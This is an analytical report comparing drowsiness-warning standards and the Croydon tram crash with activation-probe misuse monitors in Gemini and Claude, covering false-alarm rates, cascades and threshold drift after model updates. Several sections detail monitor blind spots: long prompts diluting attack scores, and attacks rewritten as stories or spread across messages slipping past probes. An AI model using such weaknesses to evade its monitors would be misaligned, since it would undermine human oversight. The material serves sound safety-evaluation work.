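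The 40% pass mark means little by itself, because even a simple timer could exceed it. In the invented drive, a warning counts as a success if it comes in the 15 minutes between the second 6 and the last rating. A timer that sounded every 30 minutes would have a 50% chance of going off in that period, whatever the driver was doing. If every drive followed the same pattern and ended with another 8, the timer would average 50%. It would also give alert drivers two false alarms an hour. The authorities would not approve it, because carmakers must show that the warning's trigger is related to drowsy driving. But a poor monitor that analysed steering could reach the same score partly by sounding often.

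### Should the law limit false alarms?

The European Commission said it set modest targets because the monitors measure drowsiness indirectly, drowsiness affects people differently, and the technology was relatively immature. It wanted "realistic and attainable" requirements. These reasons support a low minimum sensitivity but do not explain why the rule has no limit on false alarms.

One argument for limiting false alarms is that a maker can get any monitor to detect more drowsy drivers by lowering its threshold, so a minimum for sensitivity alone rewards frequent alarms. TRL adds that false warnings may make drivers lose confidence and switch the system off. It recommends a standard test with published results for both detection and false alarms, since buyers currently know only that a factory-fitted monitor has passed. TRL's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) systems* (2021)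 describes how its own research contributed to the minimum requirements, so TRL is not a complete outsider.

There are also arguments against limiting false alarms. Drivers often underestimate how drowsy they are, so a "false" alarm at level 6 may be correct. A strict limit could push carmakers towards monitors that rarely sound and miss more drowsy drivers. A test of sleepy people in a simulator gives a poor estimate of how often alert drivers would hear alarms on an ordinary commute, and measuring that would take many more hours of driving. Carmakers also already have a commercial reason to avoid false alarms, because they annoy customers.

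These objections are better reasons for a generous limit on false alarms than for no limit. Testers could count false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, without having to decide how many true negatives an hour contains. They could also ignore alarms at borderline drowsiness ratings, much as the rule already ignores some cases where the system gives no alarm at such ratings.

### PERCLOS as the reference measure

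Instead of self-ratings, carmakers may have at least three sleep experts independently rate videos of the participants, or use a direct measure such as EEG or PERCLOS. They must then provide evidence that the measure is valid and that their chosen threshold corresponds to level 8 on the KSS.

This can make the test circular. Suppose a monitor combines steering data with a camera that calculates PERCLOS, and the carmaker validates the monitor against PERCLOS. If a participant is falling asleep with open eyes, the monitor and the reference measure will both miss it, and the test will record no error. Dinges and colleagues warned against this kind of validation in 1998.

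The required evidence is only a partial safeguard because measures of drowsiness often disagree. A threshold that matches level 8 on average may not match it for a particular driver. A stronger rule would ban carmakers from using the same signal in both the monitor and the reference measure.

### Muting the warnings

Drivers may mute the warnings but not switch off the monitor. Turning the warnings back on must take no more steps than muting them, and they return automatically the next time the driver starts the vehicle. The carmaker may add a condition for this automatic return, for example that someone has opened the driver's door in the meantime. A driver who finds the alarms annoying therefore has to mute them again on nearly every trip.

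Muting the warnings may differ little in practice from switching the monitor off. The regulation also allows the monitor to deactivate itself in situations that the carmaker defines, and gives muted warnings as an example. Even a monitor that keeps running doesn't help a driver who gets no warning, unless the vehicle responds in some other way.

If a fault or a blocked sensor stops the monitor from working properly, the driver must get a constant visual signal. This is better than treating missing data as closed eyes, as the American prototype did, or silently discarding it, because the driver then knows not to be reassured by the lack of an alarm.

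The privacy rules may prevent carmakers from copying the Australian system. They require the monitor to work as a "closed-loop system", which TRL takes to mean that data cannot leave the vehicle. If so, a factory-fitted monitor may not be able to notify a freight company, the step that came with the largest drop in recorded events.

### The UN version and its planned revision

In March 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 182 by 35 votes to none. *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' online catalogue of vehicle rules, describes the proposal as based on the EU regulation, so the UN regulation probably also sets a minimum for detection but none for false alarms. It is expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals*, 2026)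 and will be binding on the EU (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563*, 2026).

A UN working group is already preparing a successor that, judging by the subjects of its meetings, will be stricter or at least more detailed. GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG* says the group plans to submit it in October 2028. At a workshop in June 2025, Loughborough presented "Fatigue detection sensitivity and specificity", according to a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a monitor correctly does not flag, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. The group has therefore at least discussed false alarms, though it may still decide against setting a limit on them.

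### Euro NCAP's recommended false-alarm rates

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, already recommends limits on false alarms. The figures below are from its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), except for the last column, which applies them to someone who drives 300 hours a year.

| State of the driver | Detection rate | False alerts per hour | False alerts for this driver |
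|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 | 150 a year |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 3 a year |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 3 every two years |
| Unresponsive | 60% | 0.001 | About 1 every three years |

The 0.5 figure also has to cover false alerts for impairment by alcohol or drugs. Euro NCAP does not explain why the rates differ so much, but a likely reason is that the car responds differently to each condition. After a drowsiness alert, the car may only suggest a rest area. If the driver seems unresponsive, it may steer itself to a stop, which could be dangerous if the driver is fine.

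Even a monitor that met the drowsiness figures would give mostly false alerts. If 1.57% of driving is drowsy, an estimate that Macek cites, 100 hours of driving contain about 94 drowsy minutes. If those minutes came in nine episodes of roughly ten minutes each, the monitor would detect about four episodes and give 50 false alerts, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

The lowest rates are also very hard to verify. The guidance suggests 60 to 200 hours of test driving, half by day and half by night. That is enough to check a rate of 0.5 per hour, which would produce 30 to 100 false alerts. But if a monitor gives no false alerts in 200 hours, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/200, or 0.015 per hour. That is 15 times the rate of 0.001 recommended for unresponsive drivers. To support the recommended rate, they would need about 3,000 hours without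 a false alert.

Euro NCAP calls these values indicative, and a monitor that misses them does not automatically lose points. An earlier draft, Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024), required a monitor to detect 40% of drowsiness to earn 85% of the available points, and 60% to earn them all. *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) leaves out these thresholds and only requires carmakers to report their detection rates.

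Test drivers can check the response to microsleep by closing their eyes, but they cannot become drowsy on command, so Euro NCAP relies mainly on the carmaker's evidence for drowsiness. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), test drivers do look for false alarms on public roads, noting any drowsiness alert they receive while feeling very alert. Euro NCAP may withhold points if a feature causes serious acceptance problems, but it does not specify how many false alerts are too many.

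Euro NCAP also gives more credit for intervening than for warning. Drowsiness detection is worth two points, 0.5 for a warning and 1.5 for an intervention. The car intervenes by making its collision warnings or automatic braking respond at least 0.2 seconds earlier, and by making its lane-keeping more sensitive. This helps even if the driver doesn't believe the alarm, and a false detection does less harm than a false alarm that interrupts the driver. Drivers cannot cancel the higher sensitivity. It lasts until the end of the journey or, in cars that can also detect microsleep and sleep, until the monitor detects that the driver has recovered.

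### What a pass mark for AI monitors would need

As of December 2026, no AI law or developer's safety framework appears to set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for activation probes. The drowsiness rules suggest what such a standard would have to specify, though this is an inference from driving to AI.

Under a hypothetical standard, outside testers would try to get a chatbot to help them make a weapon. The probe would have to flag at least 80% of the conversations in which they succeed, including at least 50% of the successes with each method they try. It could flag no more than one in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

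The standard would first need a way to decide whether the testers had succeeded. Weapons experts could read the chatbot's answers without seeing the probe's scores, which would avoid the circularity of testing PERCLOS against PERCLOS. Deception would be much harder to judge, so regulators might do better to start with harmful requests or sabotage.

The minimum of 50% for each method has the same purpose as the EU's second option. Without it, a probe could pass by catching every simple request while missing every request in code or in a less common language. The people who built the probe should not write the test conversations, just as a monitor's developers cannot be among the ten required drivers. The builders should also fix the threshold before the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold on the test data, which is reasonable in research but would make a legal pass mark too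 easy to meet.

The limit on false alarms has to be set for a particular unit, such as a single check or a whole conversation. By the same calculation as for the test drives, a company would need about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. This is far easier for a chatbot company than for a carmaker, since a large service handles that many conversations in a short time. Someone would still have to check that the conversations were harmless.

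Even this limit would leave most alarms false. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10 million conversations were harmful. The probe would flag 80 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones, so again only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a second monitor, but not if it suspends the user's account. A sensible standard would therefore follow Euro NCAP's pattern and set stricter limits for more drastic responses.

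A standard for AI agents would have to define timing more tightly than the EU rule does. The EU rule can count a warning as correct even if it comes several minutes after a driver reaches drowsiness level 8. An agent could delete a company's files in that time, so the standard would have to count an alarm as a success only if it came early enough to stop the harmful action.

A rule for AI monitors would also have to specify when a company must repeat the test. Carmakers may reuse results from another vehicle if they document that the two are technically similar. Similarity is harder to establish for AI models, because a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and further training can change those activations without any visible change in the product. The probes that Bakker and Louizos moved between models did almost as well as before on one set of questions but much worse on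 another. The safest rule would require the company to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, and to keep the old model in service until the probe has passed on the new one.

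## Misuse probes in Gemini and Claude: false alarms at scale

Without legal limits on false alarms, AI companies have to choose their own. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had to do this when they built probes for their public models, Gemini and Claude. The probes are meant to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Misuse is easier to label than deception, so the main difficulty is the number of conversations.

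### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Google DeepMind's probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It uses activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and checks the user's messages but not the model's answers. False alarms are hard to avoid because a request to break into a website looks much like a security engineer's request to test one, and both look like ordinary programming questions.

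*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that some probes trained on short prompts miss almost all attacks in long ones. The single-message attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million. To test long inputs, the researchers surrounded harmless and harmful requests with code until the prompts came close to that limit. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones.

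The failure happens because the probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. In an invented example, an attack has 100 tokens that score +5 each, every other token in the prompt scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above 0. If the prompt has 500 tokens, the average is (500 − 400)/500 = +0.2, and the probe raises an alarm. If it has 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. Averaging a driver's eyelid closure over a whole journey would hide a microsleep in the same way.

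Some probes instead use a weighted average, which counts tokens that look important more heavily. This helped only a little, because hundreds of thousands of tokens with small weights can still outweigh a few with large ones. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caught nearly every long attack but caused many more false alarms, because a prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances for a harmless word to score too high. For further tests, the researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

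| How the probe combines its token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

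The last row shows that training on long prompts also solves the problem. But the activations for such prompts do not fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The 10-token design did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. The long harmless test set had only 812 prompts, so the 1.23% rate there comes from ten false alarms, and the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

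The researchers also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better designs. A language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, and the system kept the versions that scored best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that also relies on the highest-scoring tokens and has about the same weighted error as the 10-token design.

### How much each kind of mistake should count

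The researchers had to choose an alarm threshold for each probe, which meant deciding how to trade missed attacks against false alarms. They minimised a weighted average of the error rates on several sets of validation prompts:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of misses on a set of attacks.

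These weights penalize one percentage point of false alarms as much as ten points of missed attacks, but because attacks are rare, each missed attack counts far more than each false alarm. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 attacks. One point of false alarms is then about 10,000 alarms, and ten points of missed attacks is 100 attacks, so each missed attack counts as much as 100 false alarms. If the million prompts include only 10 attacks, each missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. A company therefore can't tell from the weights how many false alarms it is accepting for each attack it stops unless it knows how common attacks are.

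The researchers gave harmless security questions a low weight because they considered occasional false alarms on them acceptable. If a false alarm blocks the answer, though, it mostly harms security professionals.

### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

The Gemini researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Prompts in between go to a language model, which uses written instructions to judge whether the request is harmful.

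The best cascade of a probe followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Flash. The paper reports in one place that 8% of prompts went to Flash, and in another that about 3% did. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Flash alone had an error of 2.04%. The probe alone had an error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

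A cascade can outperform its better member because the two make different mistakes:

| Test prompts | Probe's error rate | Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

When the probe's score was very high or very low, the probe was often more reliable than Flash, so sending more prompts to Flash eventually increased the error. But Flash can correct the probe only on the prompts it receives, so it can't catch an attack hidden so well in a story that the probe gives the prompt a very low score.

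Google DeepMind has since deployed misuse probes informed by these findings in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, though, and live traffic may contain a different mix of prompts.

### Claude's cascade on real traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from real traffic. It describes a cascade that stops Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers and updates its score with every token, so it can raise an alarm halfway through an answer. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that Anthropic made by further training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, and Claude refuses if it is too high.

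Anthropic ran the cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on the result. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the cascade would have refused 0.05%. For every million queries, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

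Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit was cutting the cascade's compute about eightfold, but the refusal rate was slightly higher with the probe than without it. The systems protected different Claude models, so small differences in refusal rates may not mean much. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the original system's 0.38% refusal rate, reported in 2025. Compared with the earlier system in the table, the drop is about a third.

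The savings do not seem to have weakened detection. People trying to get past the cascade that included the probe found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade without it. One weakness is too few to compare the rates precisely.

The refusal rate also doesn't show the cascade's precision, meaning the share of its refusals that were correct. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the 500 refusals per million queries may therefore have been correct, so the rate gives only an upper limit on how many harmless queries the cascade refused.

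The hypothetical cascade described earlier removed most false alarms because its second monitor was assumed not to repeat the probe's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this assumption. On attempts to misuse Claude, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But the two stages are not fully independent, because they were trained on the same conversations and the probe's training labels came from another classifier based on Claude. If a harmless topic is marked as dangerous in the training data, both stages may make the same mistake.

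### Requiring more than one suspicious word

Anthropic labels each training conversation as a whole, but the probe has to score it token by token. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question before one turns to weapons and the other to homework. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens at a time and give the most weight to the averages that most strongly suggest harm. The probe can then score a conversation as harmless until something harmful appears.

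A side effect of this solution is that a probe can learn to react to individual words if a few high-scoring passages dominate its training. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) gives the example of a novelist who wants a name for an invented disease and worries that "Neo-Ebola" is too close to the real one. A probe of Anthropic's earlier type flagged this request. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, argue that adding more harmless biology to the training data is not enough, because earlier probes had plenty of it and still made such mistakes.

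Their method changes how a conversation's score is calculated during training. The probe still averages over windows of 16 tokens, but the conversation's score is now the mean of its eight highest windows:

conversation score = (sum of the 8 highest window averages) / 8

In a simplified, invented example, the windows do not overlap and the threshold is 1. The novelist's request has one window at +6, because of the disease name, and seven at −2. A weapon request has eight windows at +1.5. A probe that used only the highest window would flag both. Under the new rule, the novelist's request scores (6 − 14)/8 = −1 and the weapon request scores 1.5, so only the weapon request triggers an alarm.

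In the real method, each window starts one token after the last, so a single token can belong to 16 overlapping windows, and one word with an extreme score could still raise all eight of the highest window scores. To discourage the probe from giving one word an extreme score, He and colleagues added a penalty for scores that vary sharply within a harmless conversation. They do not apply the penalty to harmful conversations, because real evidence may appear in several separate places there.

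On biology conversations with the model Llama-3.1-8B, the new training raised the AUROC only from 0.974 to 0.982, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful conversations detected rose by 35.55% (probably meaning percentage points). As in Gao's experiments, the AUROC was a poor guide to performance when false alarms had to be rare.

Sensitive words still caused errors. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that used words like the names of toxins in crossword clues, translations and similar settings. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests, and so did a language model they had trained as a classifier. A second model that reviews an alarm may therefore not correct a mistake caused by a sensitive word. Most of the probes also flagged requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Long professional conversations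 full of technical terms remain difficult too, because they can contain many suspicious windows of text even when the user means no harm.

### What averaging costs in delay

Both PERCLOS and these probes use averaging to avoid reacting to a single brief signal, such as a long blink or an alarming word. Averaging delays the alarm. The delays are easiest to compare in an idealised case where the signal jumps from one steady level to another and the alarm threshold is halfway between them. For example, a driver's eyelid closure might jump from 4% to 20% with a threshold of 12%. A plain average then reaches the threshold after half its window.

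He and colleagues use the eight-window rule only in training. When the probe is running, it keeps a moving average of 10% of the newest score plus 90% of the previous average. In the idealised case, this average reaches the threshold after seven tokens, because 0.9⁷ is just under one half.

| Monitor | Averaging | Delay | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| American truck device, high setting | 1 minute | 30 seconds | Truck travels 0.8 km at 100 km/h |
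| American truck device, low setting | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Truck travels 4 km |
| PERCLOS over the window that Dinges and colleagues suggested | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Truck travels 17 km |
| Anthropic's training window | 16 tokens | 8 tokens | Model writes about six words |
| He and colleagues' moving average | 10% newest score | 7 tokens | Model writes about five words |

At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, eight tokens take 0.16 seconds. The Gemini probe's 10-token window causes less delay than this, because the probe checks a prompt the user has already finished writing.

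Longer averages improved accuracy in both fields, up to a point. In the 1998 experiment, PERCLOS tracked lapses much better when averaged over 20 minutes than over one. He and colleagues tried four moving averages, and the one with the longest memory worked best. But detection got worse when they trained with 16 supporting windows instead of eight, because windows with no useful evidence diluted the score.

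The delay is usually acceptable for a chatbot, because the first six words of dangerous instructions are of little use to anyone. It may be too long for an AI agent, which can delete a folder with a command shorter than eight tokens.

### When the model changes and the threshold does not

Updating a model can change its activations, so an old probe may give the same prompts different scores. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold.

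In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. If a second monitor dismissed 99% of them, wrong refusals would rise from about 100 to 1,500, and the second monitor would have 15 times as many false alarms to check. Yet the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed no more than that in any of the 18 main comparisons, so a company that checked only the AUROC after each update would have missed the increase in false alarms.

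For example, suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags about 15%. The AUROC does not change, because harmful and harmless prompts keep the same order. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In 57 of 63 comparisons from the second half of the study, the new mean and spread of the harmless scores alone explained the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

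The worst case came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B, which had learned only to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions. That is a larger change than most companies would make to a model already in use. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which involved changes like this. The other nine were mostly smaller changes, such as moving from one chat version to the next, and in six of those the rate stayed between half and twice its old value. The study covered only open models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in Gemini or Claude.

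A model update can also make a probe miss more of what it is meant to detect. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Anyone tracking only the number of alarms or complaints might have mistaken this for an improvement.

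Further safety training can make a probe raise many more false alarms. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B for 25 steps on a safety dataset, and at the worst-affected layer the probe's false-positive rate rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result suggests that a company should recheck its probes even when an update is meant to make the model safer.

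*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) also found that stable AUROCs can hide many false alarms. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and reused them on later models built from the same bases. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test, but on a separate test the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were not. Tsatsos had not set the thresholds for a particular false-positive rate, so these figures reflect the probes' reliance on alarming language more than the effect of an update.

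### Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts

In the repair that Shire and Kim tested, the company keeps 1,000 prompts that it knows to be harmless. After an update, it runs them through the new model and scores them with the old probe. It then sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that the probe flags ten of the 1,000, or 1%. Nobody has to label new prompts or retrain the probe. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

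Recalibrating a misuse probe is much easier than recalibrating a drowsiness monitor, because an AI company can rerun its harmless prompts whenever it likes. The prompts must resemble real traffic, though. If they are all everyday questions, the new threshold may still produce too many false alarms on chemists' questions.

The number of prompts also limits how low a false alarm rate the company can set. At 1%, ten of the 1,000 scores reach the threshold. At 1 in 10,000, the company would need 100,000 harmless prompts for ten scores to reach it.

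Resetting the threshold does not restore detection to its old level. In the worst case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. This rose to 79.1% after the update because the old threshold was then much too low, and resetting the threshold reduced it to 35.1%. The company therefore still has to test the probe on harmful prompts, and it can reuse any it kept from before the update.

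Companies can use the same stored prompts to check whether a threshold needs resetting. Shire and Kim looked at 156 cases from the first half of the study, covering many layers of each model. A rule based on the AUROC identified only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Comparing how many stored harmless prompts the probe flagged before and after the update identified 94% of them. This method also gave an unnecessary warning in 11% of the other cases, but these false alarms lead only to another test.

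### Who gets tired of the false alarms

People in Manzey and colleagues' experiments left many alarms unanswered when few were correct. An automated second stage has no such alert fatigue, because it applies the same rule to the 151,000th flagged prompt as to the first. More false alarms still increase its computing bill and, if its error rate stays constant, the number of harmless requests it wrongly blocks.

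Human reviewers can get tired. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to read a flagged conversation and decide what to do. For every million queries, reviewing the 500 refusals from Claude's cascade would take 25 hours. Reviewing 10,000 flags from a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would take 500 hours, and 151,000 flags would take 7,550 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A company would probably check only a sample or spend less time on each case.

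Reviewers' actual workload may be quite different, because companies can choose which alarms people see. The Gemini and Claude studies measure errors, refusals and computing use, but not how many cases people review or how their judgement changes during a shift. A company could measure that change by mixing conversations whose correct label is known into the queue and comparing reviewers' accuracy at the start and end of a shift.

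A driver can ignore a false alarm and keep driving, but a wrong refusal leaves the user without an answer. Anthropic names user frustration as a drawback of such refusals. The user may rephrase the question, switch to another model or stop asking about the subject.

These refusals probably fall on a small group. If Claude's cascade refused everyone at the same rate of 0.05%, a person who sent 20 messages a day would get a refusal about once every 100 days. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than text classifiers did. The Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions. A security specialist who sent 20 such questions a day would set it off more than once a day, though a second check might clear most of these alarms. A monitor can therefore have a low average rate of false alarms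 and still be nearly unusable for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

Updating a model can increase false alarms. Shire and Kim tested a probe on 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. At one of Mistral-7B's middle layers, the probe flagged 5.3% of the prompts in the base model and 48% in the later instruction-following version.

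The company running a monitor can also grow dissatisfied with it. Cunningham and colleagues write that the original system's 0.38% refusal rate and 23% extra compute limited its use in practice. A company in that position can raise the threshold, monitor fewer conversations or switch the monitor off, possibly without its users ever knowing.

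## The Croydon tram crash: when to warn and when to brake

Claude's cascade can refuse a request on its own, but a drowsiness alarm works only if the driver responds correctly in time. In the 2016 Croydon tram crash, the driver may have regained awareness about eight seconds before a sharp curve, but he braked too late. The tramway has since installed cameras that warn drowsy drivers and, separately, automatic brakes that respond only to speed.

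### Sixteen seconds to the curve

Early on 9 November 2016, a tram carrying 69 passengers overturned at Sandilands junction in south London, in darkness and heavy rain. Seven people died and 19 were seriously injured. In *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed the approach from the tram's data recorder. The times below count down to the speed sign at the start of the curve.

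| Time | Distance to sign | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds before | 340 m | 79 km/h | Driver passes his usual braking point with the power on |
| 8 seconds before | 185 m | 79 km/h | He brakes for less than a second, then reapplies power |
| About 4 seconds before | 95 m | 78 km/h | Tram leaves the tunnels |
| 3 seconds before | 57 m | 78 km/h | He applies the ordinary brake |
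| At the sign | 0 m | 73 km/h | Tram enters the curve, where the limit is 20 km/h |
| 1 second after | | 70 km/h | Tram leaves the rails |
| About 4 seconds after | | 0 km/h | Tram comes to rest on its side |

RAIB concluded that the driver had most likely lost awareness for a time, possibly in a microsleep. He had just spent 49 seconds on a straight stretch with almost nothing to do. He usually slept five and a half to six hours before early shifts, and his phone records suggest he was awake at about 23:00 the night before the crash, with an alarm at 03:20. Part of the evidence for a microsleep is that medical examinations and tests of the tram found no other explanation.

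Regaining awareness may not have been enough. The driver said he became confused in the tunnels and thought he was travelling in the opposite direction, away from the curve. RAIB warns that distress may have affected his account, but the tunnels had few features that would have helped a driver notice such a mistake in the dark.

The last point at which braking would have worked depends on the tram's speed and its brakes:

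distance = v₀t + (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a

v₀ is the speed at the start, v₁ is the speed at the curve, a is the deceleration and t is the delay before the brakes take effect. In RAIB's simulations, the tram stayed upright at 49 km/h and overturned at 50 km/h. Slowing from 79 to 49 km/h at the ordinary brake's maximum of 1.3 m/s² takes about 114 metres if the brakes take effect immediately. RAIB's figure is 141 to 144 metres, which allows for the delay and the downhill track.

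The next table gives the latest points at which someone or something could have acted to keep the tram upright on dry rails. The driver rows include RAIB's one to two seconds of reaction time, and the last column converts each distance into time at 79 km/h.

| Response | Latest point before the curve | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brake, applied automatically | 141–144 m | About 6.5 seconds |
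| Ordinary brake, applied by a driver after an alarm | 163–188 m | 7.4–8.6 seconds |
| Emergency brake, applied automatically | 55–61 m | 2.5–2.8 seconds |
| Emergency brake, applied by a driver after an alarm | 77–105 m | 3.5–4.8 seconds |

When the driver braked, 57 metres from the curve, the ordinary brake almost certainly could not have prevented the accident. RAIB thinks the emergency brake might have prevented it. On dry rails, full ordinary braking would have been enough if he had kept it on at 185 metres instead of releasing it. But the rails were wet, so the tram may have needed more room. The reaction times come from research on car drivers, and a driver who has just woken up confused could well take longer to react.

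### Why the dead man's handle did not act

The tram already had a device to stop it if the driver collapsed. The driver had to keep pressing down on the control handle with roughly the weight of 0.6 to 0.9 kg. If he let go, an alarm would sound for four seconds, and then the emergency brake would come on.

This would have been fast enough. If the driver had released the handle at his usual braking point, the tram would have travelled about 88 metres during the alarm, leaving about 250 metres for emergency braking. But a person can lose awareness without letting go, and RAIB notes that the weight of an arm may be enough to hold the handle down. The device worked correctly when investigators tested it after the crash.

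A dead man's handle therefore monitors a hidden state, whether the driver is conscious, using only pressure as evidence. Requiring more force might detect more unconscious drivers but would increase the risk of strain injuries. RAIB lists similar failures elsewhere. When a train overturned at Waterfall in Australia in 2003, the driver had probably had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held down the pedal that should have stopped the train.

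### Cameras, objections and automatic brakes

RAIB recommended automatically slowing trams near dangerous places and researching better ways to detect inattentive drivers. The Croydon tramway started with detection. In October 2017, it installed Guardian, the camera system from the Australian truck trial, which warns drivers when their eyes stay closed.

The drivers' union Aslef objected that nobody had consulted its members, who voted on industrial action. According to the BBC's *Croydon crash*, Aslef wanted technology that could prevent accidents but saw no evidence that this system would have prevented the one at Sandilands. The challenge was reasonable, because nobody knows whether the driver's eyes were closed. If they had closed at his usual braking point, Guardian could have sounded an alarm 1.5 seconds later, with more than 14 seconds left. An alert driver could have braked, but a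 driver who thought he was heading away from the curve might not have.

The unions also said the camera's infrared light was causing headaches, blurred vision and dry eyes, and they planned strikes. The safety magazine SHP reports that about 20 Aslef members had raised concerns. Transport for London (TfL), which owns the tramway, replied that independent testers had certified the device and that drivers received less than 2% of the infrared light they would get from the sun. A main-line train driver quoted in LBC's *Train Safety Bosses Want To Put Spy Devices In Drivers' Cabs* did not want managers watching drivers sing, dance or eat at work.

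The tramway then added a system that automatically brakes speeding trams, regardless of the driver's state. TfL's *Automatic braking system for trams to be installed this year* calls it a first for British trams. A letter by Stewart (2020), of the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), explains how it works. Beacons on the track cover 13 high-risk places. If a tram passes a beacon at more than 5 km/h or 10% above the permitted speed, whichever is greater, the system applies the ordinary brake at full strength. Where the limit is 20 km/h, for example, it brakes trams going faster than 25 km/h.

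TfL and the tram operator pleaded guilty to health and safety offences over the crash, and a court fined them a total of £14 million in 2023, according to ORR's *Sandilands tram incident*.

### Acting on a state or on an action

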